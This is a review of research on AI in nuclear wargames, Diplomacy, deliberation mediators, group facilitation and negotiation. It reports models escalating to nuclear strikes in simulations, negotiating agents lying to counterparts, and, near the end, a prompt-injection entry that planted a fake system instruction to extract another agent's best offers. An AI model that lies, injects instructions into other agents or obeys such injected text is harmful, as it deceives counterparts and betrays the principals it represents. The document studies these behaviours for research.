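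Some of the prompts also pushed the models toward nuclear weapons. In one scenario, the enemy is preparing a surprise attack, and the prompt includes the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack in that scenario, where using nuclear weapons was roughly what the prompt had told the models to do.

A small test in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) supports this explanation. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory that does nuclear weapons research, put two AI-run nuclear powers into a border crisis and let them set their own goals. The two sides avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

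League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move, while Payne's chose from a list. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model, varying one feature at a time. Repeating Payne's games would measure the same model under the same rules more precisely, but would not show whether the model or the rules caused the escalation.

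The rules can't be the whole explanation, because models behaved differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis without a deadline, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Claude, playing itself, used nuclear weapons by turn 4. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human ratings, which may reward cautious answers, though outsiders cannot check this.

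Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models' failure to de-escalate comes from their training data. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by changing the training data and rerunning the games.

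The language of the prompt can also change what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the last decision in a scripted conflict. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game without risk of retaliation. The researchers changed only the language of the script. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The language has no bearing on whether a strike is wise, so at least some of these recommendations do not reflect a stable judgment.

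### Diplomacy, a game with a clear winner

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete to control Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in 2022. It used a language model, but Rivera and colleagues point out that its core planning came from a separate algorithm trained by reinforcement learning. Its success was therefore not good evidence that a language model could plan on its own.

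Later work has given language models more of the planning. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model trained specifically for Diplomacy without negotiation. In each game, it played one country while copies of another system played the other six. The systems it faced included a version of Cicero that did not search ahead. The model won 22.3% of its games, whereas seven equally good players would each win at most about 14%.

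*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations, with no special training. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately. Such contests are better evidence of strategic skill than the crisis simulations, because the rules define success and researchers can compare players by their results. But the rules reward only gains at other players' expense, so a model gets no credit for helping all seven governments avoid a war, which would be a success for a real adviser.

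### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that no one is giving a chatbot control of nuclear missiles, but that people already use AI to advise human strategists. Advising is a different job from playing a side in a simulated war. An official might ask an AI adviser what the other side will do next, what could go wrong or which options the staff have overlooked, and can reject the answer.

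Payne's games did test one skill that advisers need, which is predicting what an opponent will do. Before each move, the models made a forecast that could be compared with the opponent's next action. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the actual action 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. But 6% to 11% of each model's forecasts were too low by at least 200 points. These errors matter most, because 200 points can separate a nuclear test meant as a warning from a nuclear strike on troops. The opponents were other AI models, which may be easier or harder to predict than people.

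It is unclear how much of the models' behavior was role-play. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and models in that role wrote about using their reputation for unpredictability. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is evidence of real differences between the models, but a model that plays a reckless leader in its own style could still give a real president cautious advice.

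The models also faced no real consequences. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions they chose would affect the real world, but a sentence in a prompt may not change a model's behavior the way real danger changes a person's. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Human wargames have a milder version of this problem. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study, for example, knew that nobody would die.

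The models in these studies are also out of date. The newest model Lamparth and colleagues tested was GPT-4o, and the developers of the models in Payne's games have since released stronger models. The studies used different games, so comparing their results cannot show whether models are becoming more or less aggressive. Officials who want to use a current model would have to test that model with the prompts and documents they plan to give it.

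An adviser must also cope with situations that have no close precedent. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. The models seem to have repeated history instead of responding to the state of the game. In a new crisis, a model might likewise follow the course of a past crisis that is only superficially similar.

Panda and Reddie think AI will be most useful in wargames with human players. It could write background material, answer the players' questions about the scenario, suggest how an enemy might respond and look for patterns in the notes afterward. People would still make the decisions, so the model would need to be accurate but wouldn't need good judgment about war, which is harder for organizers to check.

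A more direct test of AI advice would adapt Lamparth and colleagues' experiment by giving an AI adviser to a random half of the expert teams and having all the teams play the same crisis. Other experts could then judge each team's plan without knowing which teams had the adviser. These judges would still disagree about some plans, but the organizers could use their assessments to check whether the teams with AI had considered more options, anticipated more of the enemy's responses or made fewer factual mistakes.

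## Experiments with AI in group deliberation

An AI system can also help a group reach a decision without recommending one. An AI mediator reads people's written opinions and drafts a statement they might all endorse. An AI facilitator takes part in a live discussion by summarizing, prompting quiet members or raising objections. Researchers have tested both in randomized experiments with people.

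### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure, which takes a group of about five people roughly 15 minutes per question:

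1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats this to produce several winners. The people rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
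6. Each person privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
7. The machine drafts revised statements using the critiques, and the people rank those. Finally, they say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The participants never talk to one another. Some human mediators work in a similar way, meeting each side privately before making a proposal.

The researchers trained both models on opinions, statements and ratings from 2,473 earlier participants. This training seems to have mattered more than model size. The machine used Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model, but appeared to outperform the larger, newer Gemini 1.5 Pro given only a prompt. Today's models are far stronger, so that comparison may no longer hold.

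### A vote among three people

Suppose Ana wants to lower the voting age, Ben opposes it and Cara is undecided. The machine drafts three statements. Statement A supports voting at 16, B supports a trial in local elections, and C supports keeping the age at 18. The model predicts these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | C | B | A |
| Cara | B | A | C |

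Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting only first choices would give a three-way tie. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Cara prefer B to A, and Ana and Cara prefer B to C, so B beats each of the others by two to one and wins.

Sometimes the comparisons go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With three statements, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest of these wins. The method also keeps near-copies from splitting the vote, which is useful because a model that writes 16 drafts may well produce several similar ones. If B beats both A and C, for example, two almost identical versions of B would each beat them too, and one of the two versions would win.

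The outcome depends on the predictions. If the model wrongly predicted that Cara would rank A above B, A would beat both other statements, and the machine would choose A, the statement Ben likes least. The participants' own vote gives them some protection against such errors, but they can choose only among the statements the machine shows them.

### How people rated the statements

The project involved 5,734 adults in the UK, including those who supplied training data. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received instructions on writing a good group statement and a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs.

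The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The lead is modest, and all the human mediators were amateurs. The comparison also left out the critiques, so it may understate how well the full procedure works. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while the mediators took several minutes.

The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and people tended to rate longer statements higher. But people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Another 155 people, who had not joined the discussions, rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

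Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether this was just because they had put work into the critiques, the researchers had 245 more people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which received the critiques. People ranked that version's statements higher, so the critiques improved the text.

### Shifts in view and the treatment of minorities

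The researchers also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index is the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The index rose by about 8 points on average after deliberation. One person changing sides adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

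Reading other people's opinions does not seem to explain the change. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their level of agreement stayed the same. Views did converge when a human mediator wrote the winning statement, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis. The benefit may therefore come from having a good joint statement, whoever writes it.

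The machine's first statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to the minority's size. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29. In the revised statements, the weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues estimated these weights by having software place each text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". The software's placements correlated at 0.64 with people's own ratings of their positions, so they are a fairly rough measure.

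People still moved toward the majority even though the statement gave more weight to the minority's views. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The researchers then recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK for a virtual citizens' assembly. Every group discussed the same nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. All the groups used the machine, so the results don't show whether opinions would have shifted in the same way after an ordinary discussion. The assembly also didn't include expert testimony, which is normally part of citizens' assemblies.

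### A facilitator in a hiring task

A live discussion is harder for an AI system because it has to time its messages as well as write them. Two experiments from 2026 tested AI facilitators in text chats among groups of three strangers and got quite different results.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 414 people choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but nobody could see all the ratings. Each member saw four public ratings per candidate, which everyone had, and two that no one else had. A simplified version, counting only exceptional ratings, might look like this:

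| Candidate | Everyone sees | Only Ana sees | Only Ben sees | Only Cara sees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Ana sees four exceptional ratings for A and two for each of the others, so she prefers A. Ben sees four for B and three for A, so he prefers B. Cara prefers C because she sees the most exceptional ratings for it. They can be sure that A is best only if they share what they know. Groups in such tasks usually spend too much time discussing facts that everyone already has.

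After each new message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and an argument for a different candidate. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote and sent that message. It was given the chat but not the ratings or the identity of the best candidate.

All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%). They did so in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) in each of two versions with a facilitator, one where it wrote to the whole group and one where it wrote to each member privately. Pooling the two versions gives a gain of 24 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly 7 to 41. The facilitator probably helped, but the effect could have been small or very large.

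It is less clear that the groups became better at finding the right candidate. The researchers counted a success only when the vote was unanimous, and facilitation made unanimous votes more common in general. If two members have found the best candidate and the facilitator gets a dissenting third to join them, the group goes from failure to success without learning anything new.

Each group had six private facts about the best candidate, most of which never came up, even with a facilitator. Groups mentioned 1.7 on average without a facilitator, 2.3 when the facilitator wrote to everyone, and 1.9 when it wrote privately. Only the increase to 2.3 was statistically significant, yet both versions of the facilitator raised the success rate equally.

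### A facilitator in a charity task

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group of three held three five-minute discussions, each about a different set of three charities. Before and after each discussion, the members privately stated how they would divide the money. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations.

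In the larger of two studies, 675 people tried three kinds of discussion: one with no facilitator, one in which Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly summarized, and one in which it checked for problems such as agreeing too early and asked questions to address them. Neither AI facilitator significantly increased agreement, though the average effects were slightly positive.

The facilitators seemed to change where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Three charities shared each budget, so the larger drop was about one-sixth of an average charity's share. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but the result (p < 0.001) is strong enough to survive a standard correction for 18 comparisons (two facilitators and nine charities).

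Transcripts suggest that a facilitator could steer a group by accident, because it often repeated splits that only one member had proposed, including unusual ones. If one person suggests giving 70% to an orphans' charity and the facilitator puts that figure in its summary, the others may treat it as the natural starting point.

Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but it did not make members' shares of the conversation more equal. It also did not improve the ratings they gave right after each discussion. On a five-point scale, they rated how heard they felt at 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version. Their overall preference is therefore weak evidence that the facilitator helped.

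People may judge AI differently before they have tried it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those skeptical of AI, were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI would facilitate it. The study did not test any AI output.

### Why the two results differ

| | Hiring task | Charity task |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Yes | No |
| Information | Split among the members | The same for everyone |
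| Views before discussion | Members' information favored different candidates | Often similar |
| Length of discussion | At least five minutes | At most five minutes |
| Model | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini |
| Main measure | Share of groups unanimous on the best candidate | Change in how similar the members' allocations were |
| Effect of facilitation | 32.6% to 56.5% | No significant change |

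The most likely explanation is that the charity groups had little room to increase their agreement. After the first discussion, their median agreement was already about 91 out of 100. Many participants who preferred no facilitator said their group already agreed. Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators may help more when members have different information or real conflicts of interest.

Splitting information among group members does not guarantee that an AI facilitator will help. Córdova and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar task in which an AI facilitator got people to share more but did not reliably make their decisions more accurate. They think their own facilitator did better because it targeted three known problems: too much information, unequal participation and early agreement. They did not test the three interventions separately, so it is unclear which of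 them mattered.

The choice of model may also have mattered. A smaller study by Parisi and colleagues compared three models on the charity task, but all three were cheaper models that developers offer for quick replies. Two of them also wrote a lot. In an average five-minute discussion, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words, while the three people together wrote about 100. A facilitator that takes up so much of the conversation may hinder the group.

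The measures also differ in what counts as success. In the hiring task, a group that agreed on the wrong candidate counted as a failure, whereas any agreement in the charity task raised the score, even if the members had just copied the facilitator's summary. A more informative experiment would test both facilitators on both tasks, using the same model, and record agreement and accuracy separately.

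Until someone runs that experiment, the hiring result is the better guide for groups whose members hold different pieces of the evidence. Córdova and colleagues give the example of the US agencies that each had clues to the September 11 attacks but did not combine them. An AI facilitator could encourage such agencies to share what they know without having access to their files. But the hiring experiment used groups of three strangers in a chat, who did not face the rules and rivalries that discouraged these agencies from sharing.

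### Choosing a few statements to represent many people

A single statement can hide how divided a large group is, so the method called generative social choice is used to choose several statements that together represent everyone. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) point out that an ordinary vote offers only the options on the ballot. The 2016 Brexit referendum, for instance, had no option between staying in the European Union and leaving it. A language model can draft new options and predict how people would rate them.

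Suppose 100 people have written down their views, and the organizers want five statements. Each statement should then represent 20 people. The method works as follows:

1. Find the statement and the 20 people for which the least satisfied of the 20 is as satisfied as possible.
2. Add that statement to the list and set those 20 people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining people until there are five statements.

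This gives a guarantee that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Suppose everyone rates statements from 0 to 10. The guarantee means that no group of 20 or more people would all give some other statement at least an 8 while each giving less than an 8 to the statement that represents them. The same holds for any other rating.

To prove this, suppose such a group existed, and consider the first round in which the method set aside one of its members. All 20 members were still available when that round began, so the method could have chosen the statement they all rate at least 8. It would have chosen a different statement only if all 20 people set aside in that round rated it at least 8. The group member set aside therefore got a statement that he or she rates at least 8, which contradicts the assumption.

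The guarantee holds for every possible statement, including those nobody has thought of. But it assumes that the model predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee that allows for errors. If predicted ratings are off by at most β and the drafted statements fall short of the best by at most δ, the result can fall short of the original guarantee by up to 2β + δ. With ratings off by up to 1 point and drafts by up to half a point, the shortfall can reach 2.5 points on the 10-point scale. Other model errors can also increase the size a group must be for the guarantee to cover it.

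Fish and colleagues tested the original method on abortion policy, using it to produce five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents. They then asked 100 new people to rate the statements and matched each statement to 20 of them. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is a good result on a divisive subject, although the researchers matched people to statements after seeing the ratings, which raises the score. The result also does not show whether an experienced pollster could have written five statements that did as well.

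The output describes people's opinions, but someone still has to decide what to do about their disagreements. If two of the five statements opposed abortion and three supported access to it under different conditions, a legislature would know more about what people think but would still have to choose a law.

### Objections to optimizing for agreement

People can endorse a text without agreeing to do anything. Ana and Ben might both accept the statement that young people deserve a voice and that voting requires maturity, yet vote on opposite sides of a bill. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement they don't fully agree with because they think it summarizes the discussion fairly. The researchers see this as useful common ground for later proposals. But the participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, so the experiments cannot show whether the machine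 would help parties whose interests conflict.

Some evidence suggests that participants didn't endorse the group statements merely out of politeness. In two-thirds of the discussions, participants said the final statement expressed their current view better than their own written opinion. They may have preferred it partly because it was better written, but it is unlikely that most of them disagreed with its content.

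A second worry is legitimacy. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. They may settle on wording that suits everyone without coming to understand or respect one another. Sætra notes that the DeepMind study did not measure how people's attitudes toward each other changed. This gap is serious if an assembly is meant to build trust between hostile communities, but it matters less if the aim is to find a policy that most people can accept.

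Other critics question the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also describes Palomo Hernández's view, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that the system's design reflects particular ideas about what deliberation is for. For example, choosing a voting rule is a political decision, because a rule that prioritized the least satisfied member would often select a different statement from one that followed the majority.

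Participants may also trust an AI mediator for the wrong reasons. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people may consider the mediator objective because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. Researchers could test this by showing people the same statement attributed to either a human or an AI mediator. If people endorse it more when they think an AI wrote it, some of the AI's advantage comes from its reputation.

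In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who designed the system, answer several of these points. They agree that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy of a face-to-face meeting, but people can be more candid because nobody is there to judge them. They also want the machine to be one part of a larger process in which people have the final say. Participants could see the machine's prediction of how they will rank the statements and correct it when it is wrong. That would address mistaken trust better than a general explanation of the system, because people could check the prediction that affects them most.

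The designers also admit that a machine built to win the approval of thousands of people might write something short and bland. They suggest working in stages. A thousand people could form 100 groups of ten, each of which would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for agreement among ten groups at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statement at every stage, but the approach still needs testing. A minority of 5% spread evenly across the groups would have no members in many of them, so its views could disappear in the first round.

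Steering is harder to rule out. The DeepMind team found no significant link between the way the machine's statements leaned and the way groups moved (p = 0.15), but there could still be an effect. The charity experiment suggests that a facilitator can shift a decision without changing how much people agree, so a check on agreement alone would miss the shift. Organizers could put the same question to several groups, each with a differently designed mediator, and see whether they reach different conclusions. This would also make it easier to detect deliberate manipulation by whoever controls the system.

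### AI agents deliberating alone

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would work only if the representatives responded to arguments roughly as the people would, and two studies of AI groups suggest that current models often don't.

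In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used AI agents to recreate 100 discussions of a logic puzzle. The people in the original discussions had tried to work out which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule was true. Each agent started with the answer that one of these people had given before the discussion, and the agents then talked among themselves.

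Full agreement was much more common among the AI agents than among people. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% ended with all members giving the same answer, compared with 85.2% of the AI groups with the model in its ordinary mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but it is fairer than the original one, which counted many human groups as divided only because a silent member had not updated their answer.

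The agents' agreement was a poor indicator of whether they were right. On the original puzzle, the reasoning agents agreed on the correct answer in 84% of the 100 groups. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic the same. The agents still agreed almost every time, but in 74% of the groups they agreed on a wrong answer.

The reasoning agents mostly reached the same conclusion separately. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, 91% of their groups still ended up with the same answer. In ordinary mode, hiding the messages lowered agreement from 87% to 31%, so agents in that mode had agreed mostly because they influenced one another.

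Most policy questions, unlike puzzles, have no right answer. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 runs with groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Two-thirds of the runs included a discussion, and the rest served as a comparison. The agents' discussions scored about as well as human ones on qualities such as respect and giving reasons. However, the agents' initial views were only about one-third as far apart as people's. Human participants moved closer together during deliberation, while the agents moved slightly apart.

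Flechtner also used an index of how well people's policy preferences fit their reasons. It is based on the gap, for each pair of participants, between how similar their reasons are and how similar their preferences are. Suppose Ana and Ben's reasons have a correlation of 0.8 but their preferences have a correlation of only 0.2, a gap of 0.6. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap, so this pair scores −0.2. If discussion raises the correlation of their preferences to 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the score rises to 0.8. Two people with opposite reasons and opposite preferences would also score well, because the index does not measure agreement itself.

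Human assemblies raised this index by 0.099 on average. AI groups given detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised it by only about 0.029, and the index fell on some ethically contested topics. The AI groups did best on practical questions, such as what to do about a local bridge.

These agents all had the same instructions, so their similar views are not surprising. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave them different values taken from real participants' survey answers. Their starting views were then more varied than people's, but deliberation did not improve the index. The follow-up covered only three topics and two models, so better instructions or newer models might still help.

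In both studies, the AI groups ended up much more alike than the human groups did. One study found too much convergence and the other found none, perhaps because Shao's agents started with different answers to a puzzle, while most of Flechtner's started with nearly the same views.

These results give less reason to doubt the Habermas Machine and generative social choice than Flechtner suggests. Flechtner doubts both because they rely on models to predict what people want, but a model that is poor at acting as a citizen may still be able to read a person's opinion and predict which statement that person will like. Real people also rated the results of both systems, including on abortion.

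The findings are a bigger problem for AI representatives, which would need to hold on to a person's values while responding to new arguments. In Shao's experiment, agents ended with the answer they had started with only 35% of the time in ordinary mode and 17% in reasoning mode. Changing an answer is often right when solving a puzzle, but a representative that gave up its owner's position on immigration so easily would be much less useful, and the owner might not notice without reading the whole discussion.

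## Negotiation experiments with AI agents and people

Negotiators have more at stake than the participants in the deliberation experiments, because they give up something with each concession and the other side may walk away. Researchers have tested AI agents in negotiations over sales, job offers and supply contracts, against one another and against people. The results depend heavily on whether the aim is a good deal for both sides or a larger share for one.

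### A job offer in numbers

Suppose a company wants to hire a candidate. The candidate has another offer, and the company has a second-choice applicant. These are their walk-away options, the best each can do if the talks fail. Negotiation courses call such an option a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".

The two sides must agree on a salary and a location. The candidate prefers this job to the other offer if it pays more than $100,000 in Boston or more than $115,000 in New York, which would require moving. The company would pay up to $115,000 in Boston or $120,000 in New York.

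| | New York | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest salary the candidate would accept | $115,000 | $100,000 |
| Highest salary the company would pay | $120,000 | $115,000 |
| Joint surplus | $5,000 | $15,000 |

The range of possible agreement is the set of terms that both sides prefer to walking away. In New York, it runs from $115,000 to $120,000. Its width is the joint surplus, the total that the two sides gain by making a deal instead of walking away.

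Each side gains $2,500 if they agree on New York at $117,500, and $7,500 if they agree on Boston at $107,500. Compared with the New York deal, the candidate gives up $10,000 in salary to avoid a move that would cost $15,000, and the company accepts a $5,000 inconvenience to save $10,000. Finding such trades is called creating value, and getting a larger share of the surplus is called claiming value. In Boston at $112,000, for example, the candidate would get $12,000 of the $15,000 surplus, or 80%.

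The two aims can conflict. If the candidate reveals how much staying in Boston matters, the two sides are more likely to find the better deal, but the company may then offer Boston at $101,000. Each side therefore has a reason to hide information that would help them find that deal.

### Pairs of students and pairs of AI agents

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on cases adapted from business-school negotiation courses. They collected 167 sessions with MBA students at an elite US university and more than 25,000 transcripts of agents negotiating with one another. Each side knew only its own payoffs and walk-away option, and the agents had up to six rounds of messages to reach a deal.

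The researchers started with 326 models and kept 13. In one screening test, no agreement was possible because the buyer of a site wanted complete freedom to change its use and the seller would sell only to someone who preserved it. A model had to walk away every time to stay in the study, so the results are for models that had already shown some basic competence.

In a job-offer case with many terms, Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the largest possible joint surplus each pair obtained. On this scale, the Boston deal above would score 1 and the New York deal 0.33. The 23 pairs of students averaged 0.874. Each model negotiated 20 times with another copy of itself, first alone and then with a scaffold:

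| Model | Share of surplus, alone | Share of surplus, with scaffold | Verified agreements, alone | Verified agreements, with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 20 | 18 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20 | 12 |

Without the scaffold, three of the 13 models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. The case gave each side an exact formula for its payoff. This suits a model such as GPT-5, which calculated its payoffs correctly 99.6% of the time against other models. Real negotiators seldom have such a formula, so this advantage may matter less outside the classroom.

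One part of the scaffold kept track of the talks and inferred what the other side wanted, and another planned goals and tactics for each round. With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students, though models that were already strong gained little from it.

However, the averages leave out negotiations that did not end in a verified agreement. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rose with the scaffold, but its verified agreements fell from 20 to 12. If negotiations without a verified agreement count as zero, its average drops from 0.754 to about 0.52. Some of these failures may have been formatting errors in the final contract, which a person could easily fix. The scaffold also made some models worse at arithmetic, possibly because it gave them more to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5's arithmetic accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.8%.

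### GPT-5 against students

In one case, students sold a small property to GPT-5, negotiating only the price. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average across 68 sessions. Its lead was statistically significant both with and without the scaffold.

The students were always the sellers, so some of GPT-5's lead may have come from playing the buyer. Zhu and colleagues studied a similar price case between AI agents, and their estimate implies that one role would get about 62% of the surplus if both models were equally skilled. An advantage of that size could explain GPT-5's entire lead. But the property case differed in its details, and the students may even have had the easier role.

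The other case was a job offer with many terms, and the researchers assigned the roles at random. GPT-5, with the scaffold, got 46.2% of the surplus and the students got 53.8%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), but 40 sessions may well have been too few to detect a real lead for the students. The students had just received coaching on how to trade concessions across issues.

Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which students with this much training negotiated about as well as professionals. GPT-5 therefore seems to have been competitive with fairly skilled people, though all the students came from one university. The developers of most of these models have since released stronger ones.

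### Lying in negotiations

Zhu and colleagues also had other language models look for lies in the transcripts, without telling them which model had written what, and checked these judgments against human ones. In negotiations between different models, the lie rate was 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 22.6% for GPT-5. Grok 4 had one of the lowest rates, at 11.3%, and still got competitive results.

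Models often lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in cases with several issues and 50.4% in the price-only case, and o4-mini's rose from 6.4% to 46.8%. One likely reason is that arguments about price tend to rely on claims the other side cannot check, such as a better quote from a competitor.

In deals covering several issues, agents that lied more than their counterparts got a slightly larger share of the surplus. The largest possible gap in lying was associated with a share about 3 percentage points higher than under equal honesty. This is a correlation, and the agents never faced the same counterpart again with a damaged reputation. A government that negotiates with the same rivals for decades would probably have more to lose from being caught.

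### Warmth and dominance

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another over a chair, a rental contract and a job. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and for dominance (being forceful about one's own needs).

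Warm agents did better overall, both for themselves and for the two sides combined, mainly because they reached deals more often. When they reached a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents did. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made but ended more talks without one.

This can favor warmth. For example, if a tough agent took 60% of the surplus but reached a deal only 60% of the time, it would get 36% on average. A warmer agent that took 50% and reached a deal 90% of the time would get 45%.

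MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", which had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Its counterparts often walked away. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well at both creating and claiming value.

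The competition cannot show that warmth caused these results, because people wrote their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. Comparing only completed deals may also favor dominant agents. If they reach deals mostly with counterparts that give in easily, their deals will look good partly because the comparison omits failed negotiations with more difficult counterparts.

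### Tricking the other agent

"Inject+Voss", one of the best entries at claiming value, used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for another AI system in seemingly ordinary input. It sent its counterpart a message that looked like a system instruction, asking for three offers, from an opening offer to a best and final one, and promising that the answers would "not be visible to me". When the counterpart later proposed worse terms than it had revealed it would accept, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to do that.

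The counterpart agents rated their own satisfaction, and Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% on this measure. Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.576 between such AI ratings and people's ratings, so the AI ratings are only a rough guide to how a person would feel.

For a government, the trick matters more than the ratings, because an agent given the minimum its government would accept can leak that figure, and the government may not find out. As a precaution, the government could withhold the figure from the agent and have separate software check each offer against it. The agent's rejections could still reveal something about the figure, as a human negotiator's can.

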